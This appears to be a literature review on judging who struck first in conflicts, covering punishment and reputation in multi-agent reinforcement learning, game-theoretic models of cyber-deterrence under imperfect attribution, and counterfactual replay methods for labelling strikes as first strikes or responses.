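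The firms have one advantage over the agents in Fishery because they all see the same price and so agree on when a price war begins and ends. Each Fishery agent knows only its own total, so a cooperator may not know that its partner has started to punish it. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024) applies the same distinction between public and private signals to firms whose pricing programs learn from experience.

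### Later work

An agent's partner can't see whether the agent takes a young fish or leaves it for them. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that reciprocity becomes harder when agents can't fully observe the favours they are meant to return. It suggests that agents may need to get better at predicting one another's behaviour or influencing it through indirect signals.

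A fuller memory would help an agent work out when the harm began. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), an agent's policy can depend on its whole history of observations, actions and rewards. In Fishery, an agent with this history could notice that fish arrived steadily for 500 steps and then stopped, which a running total would not show. It would still have to learn that this pattern is more likely to mean theft than bad luck.

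In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent sees what the others observe and do during training, but not their rewards. It learns to predict its own reward and uses the same model to estimate how well the others are doing. A running total of these estimates misjudges delayed effects. In the river-cleaning game, an agent that has just cleaned looks worse off than the rest, although apples will soon grow for it. One version of the method therefore adds an estimate of each agent's future reward. In Fishery, a similar estimate could reflect the loss of a young fish before the mature fish failed to arrive, but only if the designer let the agents see across the lake during training.

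Mohamed and colleagues also tested a "standing ledger", which keeps each agent's estimated rewards from one episode to the next and gives less weight to the gains of an agent that has been ahead. In a game where some agents must lose reward by pulling a lever so that others can leave a room, the ledger led the agents to share that job. The ledger records how well each agent has done but not how it did so, so a lucky agent gets the same entry as one that took its neighbour's fish.

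## Punishing by a mark or a record instead of a witnessed act

An agent in Fishery has to infer an offence from its own losses. If the environment marks offenders instead, other agents can punish them without having seen the offence or lost anything themselves. Researchers call this third-party punishment when the punisher had no part in the original dispute.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built such a mark into a foraging game in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). They wanted to know why human societies enforce so many "silly rules", meaning rules with no practical use. An earlier version appeared as a preprint, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020).

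Eight agents walk around a map of 33 × 12 cells for 1,000 steps, eating berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, and there are enough berries that agents don't have to compete for them. Pink berries are poisonous. An agent that eats one gets only 1 point per berry, starting 100 steps later. The delay makes it hard for the agent to learn which berry caused the drop.

In some versions of the game, certain berries are taboo, and when an agent eats one, the other agents see it change colour. Any agent can fire a punishing beam at a nearby agent. The punisher loses 20 points and the target loses 35. If the target has the colour mark, the punisher also gains 35 points and the mark disappears.

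| Target of the beam | Punisher | Target | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

- no rules, where no berry leaves a mark and firing never pays
- the important rule, where pink berries are taboo
- the silly rule, where pink berries and one harmless colour are taboo

The agents learned to avoid the poison under either set of rules, but never without rules. Groups with rules also ended up with more points, even after subtracting the points spent on punishment. Adding the silly rule, a taboo on eating a harmless berry, helped too. Midway through training, groups with both taboos earned more than groups with one, even though they spent points enforcing the silly rule.

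Köster and colleagues suggest that agents learn to avoid a taboo berry only once the others punish reliably, and that a second taboo gives the punishers more offenders to practise on. In support, they found that populations with more punishment in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation was −0.79 under the important rule and −0.39 under the silly rule, but the weaker correlation could be chance with only 15 populations.

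The paper plots punishment of unmarked players over the course of training but gives no totals. Early on, the agents acted at random and hit anyone. The populations first learned to make fewer of these hits, and they learned this fastest without rules, where they had no reason to fire. Hits on marked players then rose as the agents became better at punishing, and fell again as they ate fewer taboo berries.

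### What the mark tells the punisher

An agent sees seven cells in each direction, at most 180 of the map's 396 cells, so it misses many of the offending meals. But the offender stays marked until someone punishes it, so an agent that was at the far end of the map when it happened can pick the right target as well as an eyewitness can.

Köster and colleagues tested more or less directly whether agents will punish a player for a mark alone. They took agents from different stages of training and put each in an empty room with a marked player for up to 30 steps, without the agent having seen anyone eat anything. Agents trained under the silly rule still punished the marked player, and did so more readily than agents trained under the important rule. This is good evidence that the mark is enough. The researchers did not repeat the test with an unmarked player, so we can't tell from it whether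 the agents would have spared one. However, hits on unmarked players fell during training, which suggests that they would have.

The payoffs also determine how sure an agent should be before it fires. If it thinks the target is marked with probability p, firing gains 15p − 20(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 4/7, or about 0.57. An agent that followed this rule could be wrong in up to 43% of borderline cases without losing points on average.

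Some hits on unmarked players may result from timing rather than poor judgment. Suppose two agents fire at the same marked player in the same time step. If the program handles the beams one after the other, the first removes the mark and earns 15 points, while the second hits an unmarked player and loses 20, even though both agents saw a mark when they chose to fire. The paper doesn't specify how the program handles this case, but an evaluator could avoid the problem by scoring each hit according to whether the player was marked at the start of the step.

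The mark is either on or off, so it doesn't show when the offence happened. It also looks the same whether the berry was poisonous or harmless.

### What the marked player sees

A player can't see its own mark. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) explain in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, a draft of the later paper, that seeing it would reveal which berry was taboo and make the learning problem trivial.

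Suppose player X eats a pink berry at step 10 and gets the usual 4 points. The berry's poison won't take effect until step 110. At step 40, player P walks up and fires, and X loses 35 points. X sees no mark before the hit and sees none disappear afterward, so from what it observes at step 40, it can't tell this punishment from an unprovoked attack. Over many episodes, though, X's network can learn that hits tend to follow pink berries.

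If X fires back, its strike is a response under the log-order and perception labels, because P struck X and X knows it. It is also a response under the counterfactual label if X would otherwise have kept eating. But X loses 20 points for firing back while P is unmarked, so the payoffs discourage a feud. If every strike left a mark, however, P would be marked for punishing X, and X could then earn 15 points by hitting P and would be marked in turn.

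### Why the log-order label fails

Nobody has attacked P, so the log-order label counts P's strike on X as first, just as it does when an agent defends others against a bully. It does the same for every third-party punishment, unless the target has struck the punisher before. An evaluator who used this label would therefore count many punishers as aggressors in the populations with the best enforcement.

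The other two labels do better if the mark stands for an attack. This table assumes that marks are reliable and that P fires only at marked players, except in the last row. In the first row, X carries a mark because it struck a third player, V.

| P's strike | Log-order label | Perception label | Counterfactual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is marked for striking V | first | response | response |
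| X is marked for eating a taboo berry | first | first | first |
| X is unmarked | first | first | first |

In the berry game, all three labels are the same whether an agent punishes an offender or attacks someone at random. Eating a pink berry harms only the eater, so it isn't a hostile act. The punishment therefore isn't retaliation, and a replay has no earlier strike to remove.

An evaluator could widen the counterfactual test by removing the berry instead. X would then have no mark and P would not fire, so the strike would count as a response to a broken rule. But the evaluator would have to decide which rules count. An agent that attacked everyone who ate a harmless berry would pass this test, and so would one that attacked everyone who came within five cells, if the evaluator accepted that as a rule. Köster and colleagues avoid the question by fixing the rules themselves and counting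 hits on marked and unmarked players separately. That is the right measure for their game, but it doesn't test whether the marks that agents follow are fair.

### What a record of past behaviour should show

Marking every strike would be unfair to agents that had only struck back. Heller and Mohlin studied this problem in the large populations described earlier, comparing four kinds of record that players might see of a new partner's past rounds. The table assumes that each player sees at least two past rounds. Its last column applies the results to Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

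| What the record shows for each past round | When it can sustain cooperation | With Axelrod's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's move | Defecting gains less against a cooperator than against a defector | no |
| Only whether both players cooperated | A lone defector gains less than half of what its victim loses | no |
| Both players' moves | A lone defector gains less than half of what its victim loses | no |
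| The partner's move, but only if the opponent cooperated | In every prisoner's dilemma | yes |

With the fourth record, observers learn that the partner's opponent defected, but not what the partner did in that round. Defecting against a defector therefore does not harm a player's record.

Suppose Ann is playing Ben with Axelrod's payoffs. Ben defected against cooperators in both of the rounds she can see, and she thinks he will defect again with probability 0.9. Defecting would earn her 1 point more than cooperating if he defects and 2 more if he cooperates, or 1.1 more on average. Suppose also that she loses 2.2 points in later rounds after a visible defection, because future partners will trust her less. This loss is just enough to stop her from cheating a cooperator, which would gain her 2.

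If the record shows all of Ann's moves, she gains 1.1 points by punishing Ben but loses 2.2, so she cooperates and he goes unpunished. No size of penalty solves this, because it would have to be above 2 points to protect cooperators and below 1.1 to let Ann punish Ben. With the fourth record, her defection is visible only if Ben cooperates, so the expected penalty is 0.1 × 2.2 = 0.22 points, and she gains by punishing him. Against a partner who is almost certain to cooperate, her defection would almost certainly be visible, so she has no reason to defect.

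The second record comes closest to a log that shows a fight but not who started it. Heller and Mohlin intend it for cases where both partners complain and it is too hard for an outsider to find out who is right. With Axelrod's payoffs, a lone defector gains 2 points, then loses 3 each time a later partner defects against it in return. Deterring defection therefore takes an average of at least 2/3 of a retaliation per defection. But the victim gets the same entry in its record as the defector, so it suffers as many retaliations. Each defection then leads to an average of at least 4/3 new ones, half of them against the victim, and defection spreads until almost everyone defects.

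The third record's failure is more surprising, since it contains everything in the fourth and more. When deterrence requires this much retaliation, most of the lone defectors that a player sees are ordinary players who were punishing someone on suspicion. With Axelrod's payoffs, their share is at least two thirds in the simple case where players with fixed strategies rarely defect. But a round in which both players defected probably involved a player with a fixed strategy. Observers therefore have more reason to distrust a player who defected against a defector than one who defected against a cooperator, so they punish the wrong one and the incentive to cooperate disappears. The fourth record avoids this problem by hiding a player's move against a defector.

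The fourth record resembles the rule of standing in contrite tit-for-tat, but it excuses a defection based on the opponent's move in the same round rather than the opponent's reputation. If Ann defects because she has good reason to suspect Ben, and he surprises her by cooperating, her record still shows a lone defection. If both defect, the record hides both moves, which is reasonable for a same-step tie.

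The theorem shows that cooperation can last but not that it will arise, since universal defection is also an equilibrium under all four records. The model assumes that nobody can tamper with the record. A designer who wanted to use the fourth record in a grid game would still need to know whether the target of each strike had been peaceful.

### Punishment of cooperators in learning agents

Some learning agents keep punishing cooperators even when they can see what their targets did. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023), populations of five agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. With direct punishment, the two players decided after each round whether to punish each other. With third-party punishment, two agents from outside the pair each decided whether to punish a different player. The agents making these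 decisions saw both players' moves from that round.

An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. In one version, an agent that punished a defector got 7 points back, for a net loss of 3, along with a better public reputation. The agents didn't learn to punish or to cooperate. In the other version, an agent that punished a defector got 12 points back, for a net gain of 2, and all the populations learned to cooperate. The results below come from this version.

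| Type of punishment | Early in training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Much punishment of cooperators; defection stays common until about episode 350 of 2,000 | Least cooperation, least punishment, highest total reward |
| Third-party | Punishment falls mostly on defectors; cooperation rises quickly | More cooperation, but agents still punish some cooperators |
| Both | Cooperation rises fastest | Most cooperation, lowest total reward |

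Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that the third-party populations became cooperative too soon, so the agents saw too few defectors to learn whom to punish. In the direct-punishment populations, defection lasted longer and gave the agents more practice. This fits the results of Köster and colleagues, whose agents also learned to punish better when there were more offenders. This explanation remains a conjecture, since neither study varied only the number of offenders.

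Dasgupta and Musolesi report the share of punishments that fall on defectors, which declined in the third-party populations as cooperation rose. This measure of accuracy can fall without any change in how the agents judge. The part of each agent that decides on punishment made at least 20% of its choices at random during training. Suppose an agent has learned to punish every defector and no cooperator, but still chooses at random a fifth of the time. With two options, it punishes 90% of defectors and 10% of cooperators. If half the players defect, 90% of its punishments fall on defectors. If only 5% defect, the share is about 32%.

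Random choices can't explain why the direct-punishment populations did better, because the same setting applied to them. But to measure how well agents judge, an evaluator should divide the number of punished cooperators by the number of cooperators the agents could have punished, not by the number of punishments.

Even some of the punishments that Dasgupta and Musolesi count as just are doubtful. The game rewards an agent for punishing anyone who defected in the last round. The punisher sees only that round, so it can mistake retaliation for a new offence, a problem shared by the scores that use only one past round. An agent therefore earns the same reward for punishing a player that retaliated against a real attack as for punishing the player that attacked first.

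## One victim, several suspects and retaliation against bystanders

A state that suffers a cyberattack has to judge who did it from traces that the attacker may have forged and a list of rivals that may not include the attacker. In 1998, the US Department of Defense discovered that someone was breaking into military networks through Abu Dhabi while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses this case, known as Solar Sunrise, to introduce a model of how a victim should respond when it is unsure who attacked.

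### Three suspects and a fallible sensor

A simple calculation gives the size of the problem. Suppose victim V has three rivals, A, B and C, each equally likely to have attacked it. V's sensor, which stands for all its evidence, always names one of them. It names the culprit with probability 0.7 and each innocent rival with probability 0.15. If it names B, the probability that B is guilty is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.7

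If V always retaliates against the rival that the sensor names, it hits a bystander 30% of the time.

The result also depends on how often each rival attacks. If A attacks twice as often as either B or C, an attack that the sensor attributes to A is A's with probability 1.4/(1.4 + 0.3), or about 0.82. An attack that it attributes to B is B's with probability 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 + 0.15), or about 0.61. The sensor's accuracy is unchanged, but A is now more likely to be the source of any attack, including one that looks like B's.

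### What the attackers and the victim choose

In the model of Baliga and colleagues, a round has three stages.

1. Chance gives at most one potential attacker an opportunity, and that attacker decides whether to use it.
2. The defender receives a signal. Each possible signal has a known probability for each attacker and for the case in which nobody attacked. One signal means that everything looks normal.
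3. The defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains y from retaliating against the guilty party but loses 1 − y from retaliating against an innocent one. If the defender believes a suspect is guilty with probability β, retaliation is worth y − (1 − β) on average, so the defender retaliates when β is above 1 − y. A defender with y = 1/3 has to be more than two-thirds sure that the suspect is guilty.

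An attacker compares x with the amount by which attacking raises its risk of retaliation. In the three-rival example, if there are no false alarms and V always retaliates against the rival it suspects, attacking raises a rival's risk by 0.7, so it attacks only if x is above 0.7. It may also suffer for another rival's attack, but it can't reduce that risk by staying peaceful, so the risk doesn't affect its choice. Retaliation against a bystander deters nobody in this model, because the real attacker loses nothing when V hits somebody else.

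### Hiding behind an aggressive rival

When one rival becomes more aggressive, the others become bolder. Suppose V has y = 1/3 and the three rivals start out equally aggressive. V retaliates against whichever one the sensor names, because it is then 70% sure of that rival's guilt and needs to be only two-thirds sure. Then A doubles its rate of attack. When the sensor names B or C, V is now only 61% sure that the named rival is guilty, so it no longer retaliates. Attacking no longer carries any risk for B or C, so they will do it for even a small gain.

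As B and C attack more, the probability that A is guilty when the sensor identifies it as the attacker falls from 0.82 back towards 0.7, which in turn makes A's attacks harder to attribute. Baliga and colleagues prove more generally that if any attacker becomes more aggressive, no attacker attacks less often, and typically all of them attack more.

The spiral has a limit because suspicion depends on how often the rivals attack relative to one another. If all three double their rates, V is as sure of each one's guilt as before. The model therefore has a single equilibrium, whereas many models of crime waves have several. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a state can't deter its rivals one at a time. If the United States concentrates on China and Russia, other countries have less to fear and attack more, which makes it harder to be sure when China or Russia is responsible.

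Some attackers plant evidence against a rival. According to US officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. An extension of the model predicts that such attackers will imitate rivals that attack often and rivals whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. A signal that points to such a rival is usually right, so the victim has little reason to suspect an imitator.

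### When better detection weakens deterrence

A victim that detects more attacks can suffer more of them. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. In each round, either Israel, Saudi Arabia or nobody can attack, with equal probability. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. The table gives the probability of each signal after an attack.

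| Attacker | Iran detects nothing | Attack looks Israeli | Attack looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, at first | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, after Iran improves its detection | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi Arabia, throughout | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At first, Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. An attack that looks Israeli is Israeli with probability 0.76, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

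Then Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. If attack rates stayed the same, an attack that looks Saudi would now be Saudi with probability only 0.38, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which begins to attack at every opportunity. Many of the additional Saudi attacks look Israeli, so the probability that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli falls to 0.62, and Iran stops retaliating against Israel as well. In the new equilibrium, both countries attack whenever they can, and the chance of an attack in any round rises from 43% to 67%.

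Stronger evidence can also backfire when there is only one suspect. Suppose the United States discovers that some North Korean attacks contain code that nobody else uses. An attack that contains the code is certainly North Korean. But an apparent attack that comes from a North Korean server and lacks the code now looks more like a false alarm, so the US retaliates against it less often. In Baliga and colleagues' numerical example, North Korea then attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

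Other improvements always help in the model, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks without blaming more of them on the wrong party. A victim too unsure to punish the real attacker would even do better to miss the attack completely, because the ambiguous evidence makes it harder to be sure about everyone else. All these results assume that the attackers know how good the victim's evidence is.

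### A culprit who is not on the list

So far V has known every possible attacker. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) names several kinds of attacker that a list of rival states would leave out, including criminals, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders. These categories overlap, since some criminal groups include government hackers working in their spare time.

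Suppose a fourth party, D, attacks as often as each of the three rivals, and V doesn't know that it exists. The sensor can't name D, so it blames D's attacks evenly on A, B and C. If it names B, the probability that B is guilty is now

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 1/3) = 0.525

V still believes the figure is 0.7, but its retaliation hits a bystander 47.5% of the time. V cannot detect the mistake from a single attack, because the sensor reports a suspect as usual.

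This affects the perception label, which depends on the evaluator's prior as well as on V's evidence. With θ at 0.6, an evaluator who uses V's list of three rivals will call V's retaliation a response, while one who knows about D will call it a first strike. If unlisted parties make a share u of the attacks, and the sensor attributes those attacks to each listed rival equally often, the probability that the rival it names was the attacker is 0.7 × (1 − u). This falls below 0.6 when u exceeds one seventh.

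Successful deterrence makes V's attributions less accurate. D never faces retaliation, so V's threats have no effect on it. If the threats halve the number of attacks by A, B and C, D's share of all attacks rises from 25% to 40%, and the probability that the rival V names is guilty falls to 0.42.

Dam assumes an "open roster", meaning that no agent can be certain it knows of all the others. Dam notes that the models in Baliga et al. and Edwards et al., discussed below, both assume a known set of players.

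Dam's bound on the probability that an unseen agent acts, also mentioned earlier, comes from a formula. For an agent choosing between two courses, such as striking an agent it has located and doing nothing, the bound is

m / (m + a(n − 1))

Here n is the number of later steps the agent considers, a is its chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it, and m is how many more steps it expects to survive under the better course if no unseen agent acts.

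In Dam's example, the located agent is a known aggressor that will attack in every later step. Each of its attacks succeeds with probability 0.99, the deciding agent's own strike succeeds with probability 0.9, and a is 0.9. Over the present step and the next two, the deciding agent expects to last 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. The difference, m, is about 0.722, so the threshold is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or about 0.445.

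The result rests on strong assumptions. The agent cares only about how long it survives, nobody attacks it in the first step, the aggressor is close enough to strike back in the next, and the agent has no evidence that either course would destroy it. Unseen agents may attack the agent, help it or strike the aggressor, and their reaction may depend on which course it takes. If they never help, the threshold in the example rises to 0.471.

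Dam's threshold is for deciding whether to strike, not whom to blame, so V can't compare it with D's 25% share of the attacks. The premise that the list may be incomplete still applies to attribution, so V should reserve some probability for a culprit it has never heard of, even though it can only guess how much.

V's sensor may also become less accurate, because analysts often identify hackers by their habitual methods and AI could make those methods a poorer guide. In the preprint *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed AI agents to imitate several well-known hacking groups in simulated networks. The agents behaved much alike early in an attack, whichever group they were imitating. Later, they reproduced enough of each group's documented methods that Balassone and colleagues think investigators could mistake them for the real group.

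This is early evidence. Some of the researchers work for a company that sells AI security systems, and every attack used the same AI model and supporting software, which could explain much of the similarity. But if all attackers came to look the same, V's sensor would do no better than chance, identifying the culprit a third of the time if V's list were complete and a quarter of the time with D included.

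### The cost of not responding

Doing nothing can also harm the victim. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models this harm in a "blame game" between one attacker and one victim. The attacker is "vulnerable" if blame would hurt it, for example because the victim could counterattack or exposure would be embarrassing. The victim may not know whether the attacker is vulnerable.

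If the victim blames a vulnerable attacker, it gains g. If it blames one that it can't hurt, it loses C, perhaps because it has shown itself to be powerless. If it stays silent, it loses n. A victim that thinks the attacker is vulnerable with probability v therefore does better to blame it when

v > (C − n) / (g + C)

A victim that knows whether its attacker is vulnerable always blames a vulnerable attacker. It blames an invulnerable one only if staying silent would hurt it more than making a futile accusation. Otherwise, tolerating the attack is rational, even when the victim knows who did it.

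Edwards and colleagues apply this to Syria, which did not immediately acknowledge that Israel had destroyed a nuclear facility Syria was building. On their reading, Syria knew who was responsible but could not hurt Israel, and an accusation without action would have damaged Syria's reputation. They also suggest that public pressure led the United States to blame Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, although President Obama doubted that public shaming would work. These examples illustrate the model but don't test it, because Edwards and colleagues inferred the payoffs after the events.

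The same arithmetic works for doubts about guilt if g is the gain from punishing the culprit and C the loss from punishing a bystander. With n = 0, it becomes the retaliation rule of Baliga and colleagues. The table uses g = 1 and C = 4. It compares the choice V should make if D exists with V's choice when its list of suspects is complete.

| Cost of not responding, n | Certainty V needs | Complete list (0.7) | With D (0.525) |
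|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | wait | wait |
| 1 | 0.6 | respond | wait |
| 2 | 0.4 | respond | respond |

In the last row, V does better to respond even though it is almost as likely to hit a bystander as the culprit. V's evidence is no stronger than in the rows above, and only the pressure to act has increased. An evaluator who keeps θ at 0.6 would call this response a first strike, even though it served V's interests.

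### How the bystander's reply starts a second conflict

Suppose D attacks V, the sensor wrongly identifies B as the attacker, and V openly retaliates against B. B knows that it is innocent and that V attacked it. Edwards and colleagues point out that B is now the victim and has to decide whether to respond to V. If responding is also in B's interest, a third party or an accident has started a conflict between two peaceful states.

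This table assumes that V and B strike only when they believe somebody has struck them. The last row covers a different case, in which V retaliates secretly and B wrongly blames C.

| Strike | Log-order label | Perception label, θ = 0.6 | Counterfactual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| D on V | first | first | first |
| V on B | first | first if the evaluator allows for D, otherwise a response | response |
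| B on V | response | response | response |
| V on B again | response | response | response |
| B on C, after a secret strike by V | first | depends on B's evidence | response |

In the open case, the conflict between V and B no longer depends on D. If investigators later prove that D made the original attack, V will know that its first retaliation was a mistake, but by then B really will have attacked V. B also knows that V attacked it without cause. D started the sequence but has no part in the second conflict and has suffered no retaliation. A log that covers only V and B would show V as the sole aggressor.

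V is also likely to misjudge the next attack. B has now shown it is willing to strike V, so V has good reason to consider B more aggressive than before. V will therefore be quicker to blame B and slower to blame A or C, which can use the new conflict to avoid suspicion, as B and C used A in the earlier example.

If V retaliates secretly, B must also work out who attacked it. Baliga and colleagues raise two possibilities. B may correctly identify V and strike back, which could spread the conflict, or it may be unable to identify its attacker and do nothing, in which case misattribution acts as a "firewall" against escalation. The last row of the table adds a third possibility, in which B blames the wrong party and draws C in. Baliga and colleagues leave escalation to future work, and bystanders in their model can't strike back. The model therefore probably underestimates the harm from a mistake,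 unless the defender's fixed loss from hitting an innocent party is large enough to account for a second conflict.

In Dam's model, a witness that wants the struck agent to survive has a reason to act against the striker, even though nobody attacked the witness. V might therefore face B's allies as well as B.

### Waiting, sharing evidence and responding in proportion

V can reduce its mistakes by waiting for more evidence or pooling evidence with allies. Aambø's *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) studied how a coalition should vote on retaliation, counting an attack blamed on the wrong adversary as a false alarm. In simulations with four members, a majority threshold usually gave the best balance between answering real attacks and avoiding mistaken retaliation, and letting one member decide alone gave the worst.

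The sensor example shows how much voting could help. The next table compares three rules over 100 attacks, 25 each by A, B, C and D. It assumes that all the sensors are equally accurate and that their readings are independent of each other.

| V's rule | Hits the culprit | Hits a bystander | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the first reading | 52.5 | 47.5 | 0 |
| Wait for a second reading and respond if the two agree | 36.8 | 11.7 | 51.5 |
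| Collect four readings and respond if at least three agree | 48.9 | 10.1 | 41.0 |

With four readings, V punishes almost as many culprits as it does with one and hits about a fifth as many bystanders, but it leaves 41 attacks unanswered. These include most of D's attacks, and any response to those would have hit a bystander. The probability that V punishes a known rival for an attack falls slightly, from 0.7 to 0.65.

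The benefit depends on independent evidence. Aambø makes the same assumption and acknowledges that it is unrealistic, because allies share intelligence and influence one another. If all four allies examine the same server records, they may all make the same mistake. Forged evidence is worse, because if D imitates B so well that every sensor identifies B, the forgery would produce a four-to-nothing vote against B. The probability that B is guilty when at least three readings identify B is then only about 0.39. Allies would help V more by providing a different kind of evidence, such as knowledge that D exists.

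A milder response harms a bystander less and may give it less reason to strike back, but Baliga and colleagues show that milder responses can weaken deterrence. Suppose a severe response adds 0.4 to V's payoff but subtracts 1 if the target is innocent, while a mild response adds 0.2 and subtracts 0.3.

| Probability that the target is guilty | Net value of severe response | Net value of mild response | V's best choice |
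|---|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | −0.075 | 0.058 | mild |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.11 | mild |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.17 | severe |

At 0.525, the mild option lets V respond where it would otherwise have done nothing. At 0.7, it replaces a severe response that V would have used, so attackers have less to fear. Baliga and colleagues find that adding a more destructive option always improves deterrence in their model, but that result does not account for retaliation by bystanders. The result is therefore a weak argument for severe responses wherever a bystander can strike back.

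A victim can do better by committing to a policy in advance. In one example from Baliga and colleagues, the best policy raises the probability of retaliation after the clearest signal from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers it after an ambiguous signal from 1/2 to zero. The firm response to clear evidence deters so many attacks that an ambiguous signal becomes more likely to be a false alarm. Baliga and colleagues object on similar grounds to a proposal to hold governments responsible for every attack from their territory, because a server's location is weak evidence of who used it.

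*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, a policy article by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), therefore recommends strong retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it isn't. Another of their policy articles, *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, warns that forceful retaliation for every attack could hit the wrong party and escalate into a catastrophic conflict. It accepts that restraint will leave some attacks unanswered. For V, restraint is easiest to justify when a mistake could start a second conflict and waiting is likely to bring independent evidence. It is harder to justify if the attack is still under way, because retaliation may stop it.

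## Replaying an episode without the earlier strike

An evaluator who controls a simulation can apply the counterfactual label by replaying the episode without the earlier strike, whereas the victim of a cyberattack can only estimate who attacked it. Triantafyllou and colleagues work out how to do this kind of replay in partially observable games. They wanted to know which actions cause a bad outcome, but much of their method also applies to finding who attacked first.

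### Turning an episode into a causal model

The rules of a game give the probability of each possible next state. If an agent had held its fire at step 5, those probabilities show what might have happened at step 6, but not what would have happened in this particular episode. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore rewrite the game as a structural causal model, in which fixed equations determine everything except a set of noise variables, written U:

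- state: Sₜ = g(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, U)
- observations: Oₜ = g(Sₜ, U)
- agent i's information state: Iᵢ,ₜ = g(Iᵢ,ₜ₋₁, Aᵢ,ₜ₋₁, Oᵢ,ₜ, U)
- agent i's action: Aᵢ,ₜ = g(Iᵢ,ₜ, U)

Each equation has its own function g and its own independent noise. Once the noise values are fixed, the equations produce exactly one episode. To replay it, the evaluator keeps those values, replaces the equation for one action with a constant such as "stand still", and solves the equations again. The other agents' actions still follow from their own equations, so those agents can respond to the change.

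To replay an episode without the earlier strike, the software needs a separate random number for each chance event. If it draws all its numbers from one stream, removing a shot can change which numbers later events receive, and fruit may appear in different places for reasons unrelated to the attack.

### Two tests and two poisonings

In law, an act is a but-for cause of a result if the result would not have happened without it. Triantafyllou and colleagues apply this test to sets of actions. A set is a but-for cause if changing its actions would have prevented the outcome and changing only some of them would not have.

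The test gives an odd answer when an attacker has a backup plan. In their first example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. Without that act, the assassin would have poisoned it at the second, so an evaluator has to block both chances to save the victim. The but-for cause is therefore poisoning the water at the first chance together with leaving it alone at the second, even though leaving it alone harmed nobody.

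The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more flexible test. It lets the evaluator hold some other actions, called a contingency, as they were in the real episode, and then check whether changing the suspected cause changes the outcome. In the real episode, the assassin left the water alone at the second chance. If the evaluator holds that fixed and removes the first poisoning, the victim survives, so the first poisoning is a cause on its own.

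This test fails in the second example, where a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches, then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the evaluator keeps the poison in the wine, moving the antidote there saves the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, and the victim would still have died.

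| Example | But-for test | Halpern–Pearl test | Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chances to poison | first poisoning, together with leaving the water alone later | first poisoning | first poisoning |
| Bodyguard and assassin | the poisoning | the poisoning; separately, the bodyguard's choice | the poisoning |

### The information-state condition

The definition in the last column divides the actions in a but-for cause into two groups. An action belongs to the actual cause if the agent's information state when it acted is the same in the replay as in the real episode. Otherwise, the action is a contingency.

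In the first example, removing the first poisoning leaves the water clean, which changes what the assassin knows at the second chance. Leaving the water alone is therefore a contingency, and only the first poisoning is the cause. In the second example, changing the assassin's action alone would save the victim, so the bodyguard's choice is never part of a minimal set.

The condition helps separate acts that start a fight from responses. An agent's action depends only on its information state and its noise, so if both are the same in the replay, the action is too. A strike can therefore disappear only if removing the earlier strike changed the striker's information state. This agrees with the lag rule, since a strike can't change what another agent knows within the same step.

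A changed information state doesn't prove that a strike was a response, however, because the agent may notice a difference and strike anyway. This is especially likely if the evaluator models the agent as remembering everything it has seen, since any small change in the scene then changes its information state. The evaluator still has to check whether the strike disappears in the replay.

Under the full counterfactual label, a strike is a response if it disappears when the evaluator replays the episode with the same noise, replaces one or more of the other agents' earlier strikes with harmless actions, and blocks any backup attacks. Otherwise it is a first strike.

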